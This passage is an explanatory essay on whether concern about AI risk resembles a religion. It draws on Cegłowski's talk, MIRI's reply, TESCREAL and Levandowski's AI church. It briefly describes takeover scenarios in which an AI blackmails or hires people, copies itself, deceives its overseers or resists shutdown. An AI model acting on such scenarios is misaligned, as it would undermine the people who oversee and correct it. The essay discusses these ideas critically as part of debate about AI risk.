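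Graves praised this summary but corrected its last premise. Bostrom argues that self-improvement would be useful for many goals, not that every intelligent being will want it. Cegłowski's eleven objections appear below with Graves's answers.

| Cegłowski's objection | Graves's answer |
|---|---|
| "Intelligence" has no clear meaning, so nobody knows whether a mind could have vastly more of it. | The terms are vague, but the argument survives rewording. Some abilities clearly help with many kinds of problem. |
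| Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier, and an AI on a server would have only words. | With an internet connection it could trade shares, rent computers and hire people. |
| Einstein had a working body, but he would have needed force to move the cat, not intelligence. | People are much easier than cats to persuade, hire or blackmail. |
| Australian troops with machine guns failed to wipe out emus in the 1930s. | Repeated contests favour the cleverer side. People now fight rats with poison and birth control. |
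| People cannot build a secure webcam, let alone perfect ethics for a machine at the first attempt. | Researchers should therefore avoid needing perfection, and build AI with limited tasks and a tolerance for error. |
| Complex minds have complex motives and would not care only about paper clips. | A corporation can plan elaborately in pursuit of one simple aim, and complex aims need not be humane ones. |
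| Real AI improves when developers pour data into simple networks, which leaves nothing for it to redesign. | Perhaps, but the problem deserves early work even if superhuman AI is a long way off. |
| The cleverest person Cegłowski ever met lay around playing video games. | Companies profit from ambitious systems, so somebody has to work out how to build unambitious ones. |
| Nobody can become a great neurosurgeon by operating on their own brain. | Software can patch itself and restart, or copy itself. |
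| Intelligent creatures need a long childhood among other people. | A year of British health service data would give a machine about fifty thousand years of a doctor's experience. |
| Stranded on a desert island, the best chip designers could not make a chip, because ability belongs to whole civilisations. | Many copies of an AI could work together, and each could pass on at once whatever it learned. |

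Some of the objections would not be reassuring even if they were right. The one about webcams is about the proposed remedy, and anyone who accepts it has more reason to worry about powerful AI. The points about brain surgery and childhood would make a sudden intelligence explosion unlikely. That matters a good deal because people could then notice mistakes and correct them, but companies could still lose control of a system gradually. The examples of cats and emus are about whether superior intelligence brings power at all. Graves has the stronger argument here, since people have driven many species to extinction without trying.

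### The visitors in robes

Cegłowski thought that listeners who found the argument persuasive should still hesitate. He asked them to imagine that people in funny robes come to the door and say that a UFO will visit Earth in two years and that humanity must prepare for the "Great Upbeaming".

On the inside view, you judge the claim by its arguments. Suppose you ask the visitors how they learned about the UFO and why it is coming, and after an hour they have convinced you completely. On the outside view, you notice that they wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison. All your experience points to a cult, even if you cannot find the flaw in their argument. The visitors will also have a brilliant reason for ignoring that instinct, but that reason is another inside-view argument.

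Cegłowski uses his own experience to explain why people should distrust some arguments even when they cannot fault them. In his twenties he would drive home through the forests of Vermont listening to Art Bell, a radio host who interviewed conspiracy theorists. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He learned that he was very easy to persuade, and later found that Scott Alexander had noticed the same weakness in himself. Alexander would read a crank's version of ancient history and believe it, then read the rebuttal and believe that. The cranks contradicted one another, so they could not all be right, and Alexander stopped trusting his own sense of being convinced. He called this "epistemic learned helplessness".

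This is the best point in the talk. Being easily persuaded is an off-track process in Kahane's sense, because it doesn't track the truth. Many of the people who make the case for AI risk are, in Cegłowski's words, "freakishly smart", so losing an argument to them mainly shows that they argue well.

But the point applies only to people who have nothing except the argument to go on. Cegłowski opened with a different kind of case. In 1945 somebody at Los Alamos asked whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere. It sounded like a crank's idea, but physicists settled it by calculating that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could do this because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas our understanding of the mind is about where alchemy was in the seventeenth century. That may be true, but it is a reason to be uncertain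 about the risk rather than calm about it. If the physicists had been unable to do the calculation, their ignorance would have been no reason to expect the atmosphere to survive.

### "Religion 2.0" and the conduct of believers

The comparison with religion takes up only a short passage, under the heading "Religion 2.0". Cegłowski calls the belief a "clever hack", because atheists who would never accept God at the outset can imagine building something functionally identical to God. The machine they imagine knows everything and can do anything. It is benevolent if the programmers did their job well, and otherwise it is the Devil. He says the belief also has the urgency of a religion, since the fate of the world is supposed to depend on acting now, and that it comes with appeals for money. He adds that ideas which appeal to religious instincts are hard to uproot once they take hold.

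In a later note he lists four routes to immortality. A kind AI might keep people's bodies young, or scan their brains into a computer. It might reconstruct the dead from surviving records and other people's memories. And if the world is already a simulation, whoever runs it might restore the dead from a backup.

Urgency and fundraising are poor evidence of religion, because every campaign against a danger has both. The four immortalities are much more distinctive, but they are hopes, like the promises Geraci collected, and a person can fear AI without sharing them.

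Cegłowski also says that believers multiply trillions of future lives by a tiny probability and conclude that AI research matters more than malaria, war or global warming. He had heard this kind of reasoning under communism, when the authorities said that ordinary comfort had to wait until they had fixed the world. He adds that clever people who expect a machine to take over the world may decide to take it over first. As a result, he says, the industry is full of rich men who see themselves as the hero and don't want a supporting role.

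Cegłowski called the worst effect "AI cosplay", meaning that believers start behaving as they imagine a superintelligence would. Bostrom lists six things an AI would have to master to take over: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Cegłowski thought that believers in Silicon Valley were working through the list themselves. His favourite example was Sam Altman, then head of the start-up funder Y Combinator, who had teams working on reinventing cities and was involved in election politics behind the scenes. Some rationalists, he reported, called people they considered ineffective "non-player characters", after the background figures in video games. He compared such believers to nine-year-olds in a tent who frighten themselves with their own shadows, and said that they were neglecting surveillance and the ways people use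 automated systems to exploit one another.

A few anecdotes cannot show how common this behaviour is, and Cegłowski does not compare believers with other ambitious people in the same industry. If the charge is accurate, the public has a reason to keep such people away from power, whether or not they are right about AI.

His last major complaint is that AI risk is "string theory for computer programmers", because it is fun, interesting and "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". With nothing to stop them, he says, people can reason from first principles to absurd conclusions. He thinks enthusiasts even give each other more credit for more outlandish ideas, because they admire the courage to follow the reasoning to the end.

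### The reply from MIRI

Graves concedes that appearances are evidence, so people should think an idea less likely if it looks weird or crankish. But he argues that good arguments "screen off" this evidence, meaning that appearances add little once you have examined the arguments. Suppose two people both look vaguely like cranks. One expects UFOs to land in Greenland within a century but can't give a good reason, while the other expects human-level AI within a century and can give good reasons. Once you have heard them both out, you have little further use for your first impressions of them.

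Graves also disputes that concern about AI looks bad from the outside. He names ten established researchers, among them Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton. The list shows that even in 2017 the subject was not confined to people who looked like members of a cult. But it isn't a survey, and a sceptic could have listed equally eminent doubters.

The screening argument works well for anyone who can judge the arguments. A radiologist who has studied a scan doesn't need to know which medical school her colleague attended, but a patient who can't read the scan may have no other way to judge the colleague's opinion. Cegłowski spoke as someone who had learned not to trust his judgement of strange ideas, so the two men are partly giving advice to different people.

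In MIRI's reply, Graves answers the comparison to religion by saying that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, but medicine can do it, and the only way to tell them apart is to look at the arguments and the results. He treats the strange beliefs about nanotechnology and conquering the galaxy as separate from the case for AI safety, though he adds that anyone who had accurately predicted the Industrial Revolution would have sounded extreme. He doubts that we live in a simulation, and sees no connection between fear of AI and the industry's demand for personal data. He answers the charge of grandiosity by saying that we should start out doubting that we live at a pivotal moment, but that such moments have occurred, as when people took up farming, and enough evidence could show that this is another.

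He accepts more of what Cegłowski says about conduct. He agrees that treating people as pawns is dangerous, and that developers should give the first very capable systems modest goals so that mistakes do less harm. But he doubts that people who work on AI safety are any worse than other programmers, and remarks that nobody would base the nuclear safety budget on the temperament of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. He hoped that in ten years the work would "just feel like normal research" rather than heroic.

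Graves admits that the difficulty of testing predictions is "a huge problem". MIRI tried to address it by stating its ideas precisely enough for others to find the mistakes. That helps with errors of logic, but a precise theory can still describe machines that nobody will ever build. Graves denies that the field rewards craziness, because researchers paid more attention to Bostrom's careful arguments than to Kurzweil's. He answers the comparison with alchemy by saying that a machine might solve problems very well even if nobody, including its makers, understands consciousness.

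Graves objects more generally that the outside view works equally well against people who are right. Anyone who had bet against the Wright brothers because so many others had wrongly believed they could fly would have lost the money. Norman Borlaug, the plant scientist whose wheat is often credited with saving a billion lives, could never have persuaded an outside-view sceptic in advance that he would do so. That is true, but the sceptic would have been reasonable to doubt Borlaug until he had wheat to show. Graves's examples show that evidence should override the outside view, but they don't justify ignoring it before the evidence arrives. His better point is that missing every "first" does little harm when people can easily run another experiment, but they may not get a second chance with a technology that could kill everyone.

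He ends with five propositions, and says that he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski if he stopped believing any one of them:

- An AI can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent.
- Other things being equal, more computational ability brings more power.
- Such ability can feed a loop of self-improvement in which capability doubles in a time closer to weeks than to years.
- Companies have strong economic reasons to build systems that pursue goals on their own.
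- Engineers would find it easier to build a general problem-solver without empathy than one with it.

Closed sects rarely publish a list like this. The third proposition is the most useful because it includes a rate that people can compare with what happens.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much an unflattering resemblance should count. The numbers here are invented, not estimates of AI risk. Suppose you give an alarming claim a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, before looking into it. You notice that the people making it resemble a doomsday sect, and you judge this resemblance five times as likely among false claims as among true ones. You then find direct evidence, such as a laboratory result, that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

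1/9 × 1/5 = 1/45, a probability of about 2%

1/45 × 10 = 10/45, a probability of about 18%

The resemblance is useful evidence. Without it, the same laboratory result would have taken you to odds of 10 to 9, about 53%. But it doesn't settle the question. After weighing both, you end up more worried than you were at the start, while someone who considered only the robes would have stopped at 2%.

Cegłowski and Graves disagree about how much each factor in the example should count. If Graves is right that arguments screen off appearances, the factor of five shrinks towards one as you study the evidence, and the probability rises towards 53%. Cegłowski would dispute the factor of ten. Clever advocates can make a persuasive case for a false claim almost as easily as for a true one, so being persuaded might be only twice as likely if the claim is true, which would make the odds 2 to 45, or about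 4%. His objection is much weaker when the evidence is a measurement rather than an hour of talk on the doorstep.

### Sects or scientists

The factor of five depends on which earlier claims you compare with this one. An essay on the Social Science Research Council's website sets fear of AI beside Wikipedia's list of predicted dates for the apocalypse, which has more than 200 entries, most of them connected with Judaism, Christianity or Islam. Those predictions have a terrible record, but the record could not look much better, because if one had been correct, nobody would be left to add it to the list.

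Scott Alexander discusses this kind of argument in a 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten. It holds that people once feared coffee would cause social disorder and it turned out to be harmless, so AI will be too. According to algon33's *The doomers were right*, LeCun is among those who have made the comparison. Alexander replies that people also failed to worry enough about tobacco and leaded petrol, and that many predictions of mass death have come true. Anyone who appeals to past panics therefore has to show that false alarms outnumber the warnings people wrongly ignored, and he thinks nobody has done so. He is equally critical of a story Russell likes to tell in support of Alexander's own side, in which the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Szilárd thought of the chain reaction. Alexander objects that the story adds nothing to what everyone already knew,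 that experts have sometimes been wrong about what is impossible.

Scientists' warnings about health and the environment are a more favourable comparison for concern about AI. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases in which critics said that governments had regulated a danger that did not exist. They found that only four were false alarms, including the American swine flu campaign of 1976 and the restrictions on saccharin. In about a third of the cases the risk was real, and in another third the science was still unsettled. These figures don't measure how often warnings come true, because Hansen and Tickner started from cases that critics had already disputed, not from a sample of all warnings. Their count of four also excludes false alarms that never led to regulation, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism,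 which they put in a separate category. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the study labelled highly uncertain risks as "real".

Suppose, again with an invented figure, that specialists are twice as likely to warn about their own technology when the danger is real. The odds of 1 to 9 then become 2 to 9, and the direct evidence raises them to 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%. With sects as the comparison class, the probability was 18%, even though the technology is the same in both calculations.

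Concern about losing control of AI partly fits both classes. Forecasts with dates and hopes of paradise resemble prophecy, while an engineer's warning that a system may evade its overseers resembles a chemist's warning about a solvent. A critic who starts at odds of 1 to 9 because past prophecies failed, then divides those odds by five because the believers look like prophets, counts the same history twice. Since reasonable people can choose either class, neither should carry much weight where there is direct evidence.

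### "The AI Messiah"

Cegłowski was an outsider, but people within effective altruism have made the same argument. In *The AI messiah*, Briggs (2022) asked readers of the movement's online forum to imagine a man who announces that God is coming to Earth, perhaps in 200 years and perhaps in 20. The man says that people will have heaven if they prepare, and will die or live in hell if they don't. Briggs thought that most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment had this form, and he gave such arguments almost no weight because every earlier one had been wrong. Surveys of experts who already accepted the claim seemed circular to him. He also observed that effective altruists pledge their devotion, tithe, eat special diets and discuss key texts in small groups, and said it might not be surprising if some wanted to prepare for a messiah.

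Many of the replies disputed which cases AI risk should be compared with. One reader proposed three: a physicist in 1942 warning about atomic weapons, a doctor in January 2020 warning about a new disease, and an Aztec scout in 1519 reporting strangers in giant boats. The reader noted that the Aztecs' priests had a poor forecasting record, but the Spaniards were real and destroyed the empire. Briggs answered that he meant only claims about a godlike being who brings either paradise or ruin. Nearly all the examples that fit this definition are religious, and so nearly all are failures. A class this narrow is easy to defend, but it is weak evidence about a machine because it leaves out every previous technology.

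Another reader accepted that the base rate was low but defended the community's methods. He argued that its members invite criticism and think for a long time, so they should reach the truth more often than most people who expect the world to be transformed. He was very worried that this might change. His defence depends on the evidence for those methods, and members of most movements think well of their own reasoning. A third reader asked what we should think if the man could show that prayers to the approaching god already worked, worked better every year, and were making companies billions. This is the best of the replies because it points to a product that anyone can test, which a visitor in robes cannot offer.

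Briggs later distinguished two ideas that he had conflated. He still thought messianic claims about AI were very likely wrong, and he suspected that people from cultures shaped by Judaism, Christianity or Islam use such stories to express their hopes and fears. But he did not think this was a reason to be complacent about AI.

### The talk after ten years

People were still discussing the talk in 2026. In December 2016, Boing Boing (2016) reprinted part of it, and a thread about it on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, drew 580 comments. Another thread in 2018 drew 248. In June 2026, thoughtpeddler posted a new thread on the same site, *Superintelligence* (2026), and the next day Boing Boing published an approving summary of the talk, *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026).

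Several of the objections look weaker now than they did in 2016. Cegłowski was right that AI would advance by training fairly simple networks on enormous amounts of data, but wrong to conclude that such systems could contribute nothing to their own improvement. Developers now use AI to write code and produce training data for its successors. His picture of a machine stuck on a server with nobody to carry out its instructions is also out of date, because companies give AI agents access to email, web browsers and other people's computers. AI has not needed decades of upbringing either. Developers train a model in months and then run as many copies as they can afford. As for the cat example, a commenter in the thoughtpeddler thread pointed out that owners get cats into carriers all the time, and that people can do it to a tiger by drugging its food.

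The scenario he mocked also looks dated. In his parody, a joke-telling robot improves itself over a weekend and is tens of thousands of times funnier by Monday. Progress has instead come through a succession of models, each of which needed huge data centres and a lot of human work. The old fear of an AI that takes every request literally, like a genie, seems out of date too. Another commenter noted that current models are generally good at understanding what people mean but often bad at carrying it out. However, an AI may understand a request perfectly and still pursue something else, so better understanding removes only one of the routes to disaster.

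Some of what he said needs little revision and doesn't depend on whether fear of AI is a religion. "Intelligence" is still an imprecise word for systems that far exceed people at some tasks and fail at others. Software is still insecure, which remains a reason for worry. His warnings about surveillance and about power in the hands of a few technology executives have held up best. One reader of the passage on Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote in 2026, "How right the author was".

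The outside view also needs fresh evidence. When Cegłowski spoke in 2016, a listener could fairly picture AI risk as the preoccupation of a small and peculiar group. Hinton and Tsimerman are harder to picture as members of a cult, and safety research is now an ordinary job at several large companies, much as Graves hoped. Respectable people can be wrong together, but anyone who relied on appearances in 2016 should also take them into account in 2026.

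Of the claims in the talk, the one about experiments has been most affected by later developments. Boing Boing's summary quotes Cegłowski as saying that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment" but omits the qualifier "given our current technology", which limited the claim to 2016. Researchers can now test whether AI models deceive their overseers or resist shutdown, although critics still argue that no result would persuade believers that they were wrong.

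## TESCREAL and the religious language of AI's builders

Cegłowski mainly had in mind people who fear superintelligence. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, make a similar comparison but extend it to the people who are racing to build one. In 2023 they began using the acronym TESCREAL (pronounced "tess-cree-all") for seven overlapping ideologies, and in April 2024 they made their full case in the journal *First Monday*. Torres had taken part in the movement for about a decade before coming to see it as dangerous. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in June 2023, Torres describes its worldview as essentially a "religion" for atheists. The letters stand for:

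- transhumanism, which holds that people should use technology to become healthier, cleverer and longer-lived, until they are no longer quite human
- Extropianism, an early libertarian branch of transhumanism that hopes for unlimited growth in intelligence and lifespan
- singularitarianism, which expects self-improving AI to bring about the singularity
- cosmism, which in its modern form wants our descendants, many of them digital, to spread through space and re-engineer the universe
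- rationalism, which here means the rationalist community's effort to reason better, not the older philosophical doctrine
- effective altruism, which uses evidence and calculation to do the most good
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future because most of the people who will ever live may live then

Torres compares the seven to suburbs that have sprawled until nobody can see the boundaries between them.

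### The argument of the 2024 paper

Gebru and Torres wanted to know why so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any mental task at least as well as a person, and how this became a dominant goal in the field, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the site of Gebru's research institute, DAIR. Jaiswal (2025), also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that they read what leading figures had written, used investigative journalism to trace funding, and drew on histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They concluded that the builders had inherited the goal from an ideology, an explanation that covers people who hope for AGI as well as people who fear it.

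The argument is strongest on people and money. According to Globaia, which has published a digest of the paper, Bostrom was an active Extropian in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and helped to found longtermism. Yudkowsky was also an Extropian before he founded LessWrong and the institute that became MIRI. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the phrase "artificial general intelligence", took part in the Extropian movement and wrote a cosmist manifesto. The funders overlap as well. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in DeepMind and helped to found two organisations that study existential risk. According to Gebru and Torres, Tallinn, Musk, Thiel, Altman and a few other very rich men have together put tens of billions of dollars into the TESCREAL bundle.

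These links show that a small circle helped to start the industry, but not how much that circle's ideas matter now. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, and presents ideology as the other part of the explanation. Ideology seems to explain the most about the years around 2010, when DeepMind began and AGI had no obvious customers. It explains less about today's spending, because a company with no interest in the far future would still build a product that sells.

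Gebru and Torres also trace the bundle back to eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. The first wave of eugenics started with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, and its campaigners wanted to control who had children. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in a second wave, which emerged in the 1990s as genetic engineering raised the prospect of "improving" people within a single generation. As evidence that the old attitudes survived, they cite messages ranking races by intelligence, which were sent to an Extropian mailing list in 1996. Bostrom sent a racist email to the same list. He apologised for it in 2023, but Torres found the apology unsatisfactory. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the idea that less intelligent people might have more children,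 among the existential risks. Gebru and Torres also describe a system for scoring people that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, it took points away from anyone with an IQ below 120. It rated people who worked on AI above those who worked on poverty or climate change.

This is good evidence that some leading figures had an ugly preoccupation with IQ. It may have biased their view of AI, since people who prize intelligence above everything else are likely to overestimate what a superintelligent machine could do. That would be an off-track influence of the kind Kahane describes. But it affects only one part of the case for concern, because the question of whether an AI would resist shutdown doesn't depend on views about IQ.

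The comparison with religion comes from the pairing of utopia with apocalypse. In the writings that Gebru and Torres examine, an AGI with the right values solves all of humanity's problems, while one with the wrong values brings "doom" by default. Silva (2026) explains in *Whose Safety?* that they liken this pairing to Christianity and other religions. In Torres's more detailed version, heaven is a future that people build for themselves, the company Alcor freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them, and a superintelligence is either God or, in Musk's word, a "demon".

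Moynihan's distinction between apocalypse and extinction seems to count against this, because a person can fear extinction without expecting paradise. Torres has some evidence, however, that the fear and the expectation go together even in the most pessimistic cases. When somebody asked Yudkowsky how many deaths would be acceptable to prevent AGI, he answered that enough people must survive to reproduce and feed themselves. In that case, he said, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

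Gebru and Torres end by recommending that developers build systems with well-defined uses, because nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything. They add that companies that talk about saving humanity from AGI escape blame for the harm they are already doing. Their advice about testing doesn't depend on what they say about Huxley or heaven. Graves, who worked for one of the organisations they criticise, also wanted developers to give AI limited tasks, as he wrote in his reply to Cegłowski.

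### Who belongs to the bundle

Brennan complains in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Torres treats people who want opposite things as followers of a single creed. The essay appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite halt to AI research because he expects it to kill everyone. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who for a time called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, thinks people who delay AI are to blame for deaths. Brennan concedes that the two men share some unusual assumptions: that human minds are not special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread to the stars. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would likewise notice that both believed in elections. "Liberal democracy" is a useful name for what the two parties share, but it doesn't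 help predict how anyone will vote.

Torres's definitions make the problem worse. The Truthdig article first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone with links to more than one of the seven ideologies. An effective altruist who gives money to malaria charities and reads LessWrong would meet the looser definition even if they had never heard of Extropianism. Such people seem to be common. *Against TESCREALISM*, an essay by an effective altruist, reports that its author and most of the author's friends in the movement don't know what about half of the seven terms mean. The writer RU Sirius, a longtime associate of transhumanism, wondered in the introduction to an interview with Torres whether many people "buy into the whole philosophical bundle". Torres later wrote, in a list of frequently asked questions, that effective altruists who care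 only about global poverty or animal welfare are not TESCREALists. The correction is sensible, but it means that one can infer little about a person's views on AI from their membership of one of the seven movements.

*Against TESCREALISM* also objects that a critic can discredit anything by grouping it with some bad things and naming the group. This objection goes too far, because Gebru and Torres have documented real overlaps, especially between rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The philosopher Seth Lazar is more measured, calling their account "highly polemical" and saying it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder".

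Sharing an intellectual ancestry with eugenicists does not show that someone shares their beliefs either. Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical method of regression, which researchers who detest his politics use every day. Anyone who claims that today's safety researchers hold eugenic views needs evidence of what those researchers themselves believe. The mailing list and the scoring system are offered as such evidence, but they concern a small number of people, and the messages are 30 years old.

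Many people who fear losing control of AI fall outside the TESCREAL bundle. Gowers came to the subject from mathematics and a worry about climate change, and Croft, as a bishop, presumably doesn't need a religion for atheists. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, trace some of the technical worries to problems in control theory that researchers described in the mid-twentieth century. They also report the reply that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the early advocates of prevention believed. Gebru and Torres answer that the ideologies drive the race to build AGI even though not everyone who takes part accepts them. This answer protects their account of the industry but gives up any general claim about why individuals are worried, so the bundle alone cannot debunk anyone's fear of AI.

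### Does the fear depend on the far future?

Torres considers the bundle dangerous largely because of longtermist arithmetic. Suppose, as Bostrom did, that there is a 1% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² digital lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰, would then save on average

0.01 × 10⁵² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

That is more than a hundred billion billion times the present population of the world. Anyone who took this sum literally could use it to justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today, and Torres fears that somebody will.

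Brennan answers that philosophers generally treat such results as paradoxes and look for ways out of them, and that no significant number of people have reorganised their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. Those who work on AI risk mostly think that the danger is large and close. Hubinger's minimum estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade shows why this makes a difference. With eight billion people alive,

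0.1 × 8 billion = 800 million deaths

on average, without counting anyone in the far future. Someone who rejects longtermism entirely should still be alarmed if that probability is right, and someone who accepts longtermism can ignore AI if the probability is tiny enough compared with other risks. Brennan therefore thinks that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts.

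Torres's views on AI policy support this reading. According to Brennan, Torres favours a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. That is far closer to Yudkowsky's position than to Andreessen's, even though the acronym groups Yudkowsky with Andreessen and places Torres on the opposing side.

### The same network without the faith

Ahmed and colleagues described much the same network in 2023 without calling it a faith. In Silva's summary, they regard AI safety as an "epistemic community", a term from political science for specialists who share methods, standards of evidence and policy aims. Its members study how to align, interpret, evaluate, control and govern AI. They share a commitment to preventing catastrophe, a set of methods and overlapping funders. The community grew up mainly outside universities and has its own vocabulary and favourite sources. Silva calls it insular,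 and Ahmed and colleagues point out that what counts as catastrophic depends on who defines it.

This account explains some features that look religious from outside. Specialists in any field read the same texts, and newcomers have to learn the jargon before anyone listens to them. Critics who suspect a closed network of experts can also ask who pays for the research and which subjects it neglects, and these are better questions than whether the field has a heaven or heretics.

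To investigate the neglected subjects, Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers about AI safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. That is very few, even though Silva's method produced part of the gap by putting discrimination under ethics, loss of control under safety, and each paper in only one category. Silva also stated in advance which results would contradict the paper's expectations, which most people who call the field a cult have not done.

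Silva also accepts the TESCREAL account, and the two are compatible. But Ahmed and colleagues need fewer assumptions, since they can describe who works with whom without explaining the members' hidden desires. Their description would also fit climate scientists, so it doesn't settle whether the community's warnings are true.

### Way of the Future

Some people who build AI also use religious language, which suggests that such language isn't simply a symptom of fearing AI. The first person known to register a church for worshipping AI was Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who co-founded Google's self-driving car programme. He founded the non-profit Way of the Future in California in September 2015, Hackett reported in *The Self-Driving Car Engineer Uber Fired After Google Sued Worships AI—Literally* (2017). Its stated purpose was "the realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based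 on Artificial Intelligence", according to Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021). Levandowski told *Wired* that this god would not make lightning or hurricanes, but he didn't know what else to call something "a billion times smarter than the smartest human".

He therefore agreed with the most worried safety researchers that machines would one day be in charge, but he wanted to help bring that about and make the handover peaceful. Valentino (2024), in *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that he also hinted that people who opposed the church might live as livestock instead of pets.

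For its first two years the church reported no activities, assets, income or expenses. In 2017 Google sued Uber, Levandowski's new employer, and accused him of taking 14,000 confidential files. On 16 May Uber threatened to dismiss him if he did not co-operate. The next day he drafted bylaws that kept him in charge of the church until he resigned or died. By the end of that year the church had about $175,000 in the bank, and the sum never changed. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets and was sentenced to 18 months, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of it. The church was formally dissolved at the end of 2020, according to Axios, which cited state and federal records. Its money went to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation.

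In November 2023 Levandowski announced that he was reopening the church and told Bloomberg that "a couple thousand people" had joined. A year later Valentino looked for them online and, apart from filings and news articles, found only a Reddit group with 342 members. The group had a weekly prayer, but nobody would confirm that Levandowski had anything to do with it.

Way of the Future was legally a religion, and its founder, Levandowski, spoke of God and worship, but it fits poorly with the five-feature list that scholars use. Engineers would have built its god, so the god is not superempirical, and before the church closed it had no known rituals and no visible congregation. A rationalist group house has more of the social life of a religion than this church did. When Valentino asked the anthropologist Webb Keane whether it was a church, a cult or a cover for something shadier, Keane replied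 that only Levandowski could say.

### The optimists' creeds

Kurzweil is a better example of a believer. In the Associated Press story that quoted Geraci, a reporter asked Kurzweil whether he considered AI his religion, and he eventually said "Yes". He explained that his view of the future affects his attitude to being alive and what he does with his time, which makes it religion in Tillich's sense. This is only one remark in an interview, but Kurzweil's books supplied much of Geraci's evidence. He still expects people to merge with AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on AI, considers the scientific case for such theories no stronger than the case for a religious afterlife.

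Some people see religious hope and hope in technology as the same. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein describes a conversation with Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, who said that the resurrection of the dead and the singularity were "the same thing" to him. Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, thinks that tech culture keeps reusing religious ideas because people fear death and find it comforting to feel in charge of their own destiny. Dylan Baker, a researcher at Gebru's institute, similarly told the Associated Press that people turn to cults "when the future feels scary and uncertain". Both explain belief as a response to anxiety about control, and Epstein applies this to people who look forward to AI as well as people who dread it.

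In October 2023 Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which repeatedly begins sentences with "We believe" and closes with a list of "patron saints". Four months earlier he had called concern about AI risk a cult. The repeated phrase is weak evidence of religion, since manifestos usually declare beliefs. His treatment of opponents is more revealing. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes his claim that slowing AI down will cost lives and that deaths it could have prevented are "a form of murder". *Deep Hype* connects this with longtermism, but Andreessen's examples are car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, which kill people now. He reasons like a doctor who wants regulators to approve a drug faster, and that argument depends on whether the drug works and is safe. Calling opponents murderers makes it harder for anyone to ask the same about AI.

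Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement whose name plays on effective altruism, have gone further and called it a "meta-religion". Its founding notes urge people to follow the "will of the universe", meaning a supposed tendency in physics towards civilisations that capture more and more energy. Geraci found the same pattern in Moravec and Kurzweil, who replaced God's plan with evolution. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, identifies a broader version of the idea, in which technology is an unstoppable force and the change it brings solves problems better than anything else can. The study finds that this belief sometimes becomes a "quasi-religious faith", and notes that longtermism can be a reason either to fear extinction or to build AGI quickly.

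Certainty about the outcome is one of the more distinctive features of apocalyptic belief. Accelerationists resemble apocalyptic believers more closely in this respect than most safety researchers do, since someone who gives extinction a 10% chance does not think the outcome is predetermined.

### Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel has used religious language against people who want to hold technology back. In lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, he argued that the Antichrist would win power by talking constantly about catastrophe and offering safety from it. He thought that in our time such a figure would want to stop science. Reporters who heard recordings quoted him naming Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as people of this type. Thiel is a Christian and means this language as more than a figure of speech. He has told an audience at Stanford's Hoover Institution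 that modern technology has an apocalyptic dimension, and that it may be strange "not to try to relate it to the biblical tradition".

An atheist could accept Thiel's serious point that a government powerful enough to stop AI research everywhere could do a great deal of harm. Anyone who proposes a global ban should therefore explain what would restrain the people enforcing it. Bringing in the Antichrist adds only a reason to distrust people for giving warnings, since on Thiel's theory, the more persuasive a warning is, the better the person giving it fits the prophecy. This gives anyone who accepts the theory a clever reason to ignore objections, like the one Cegłowski's visitors in robes had.

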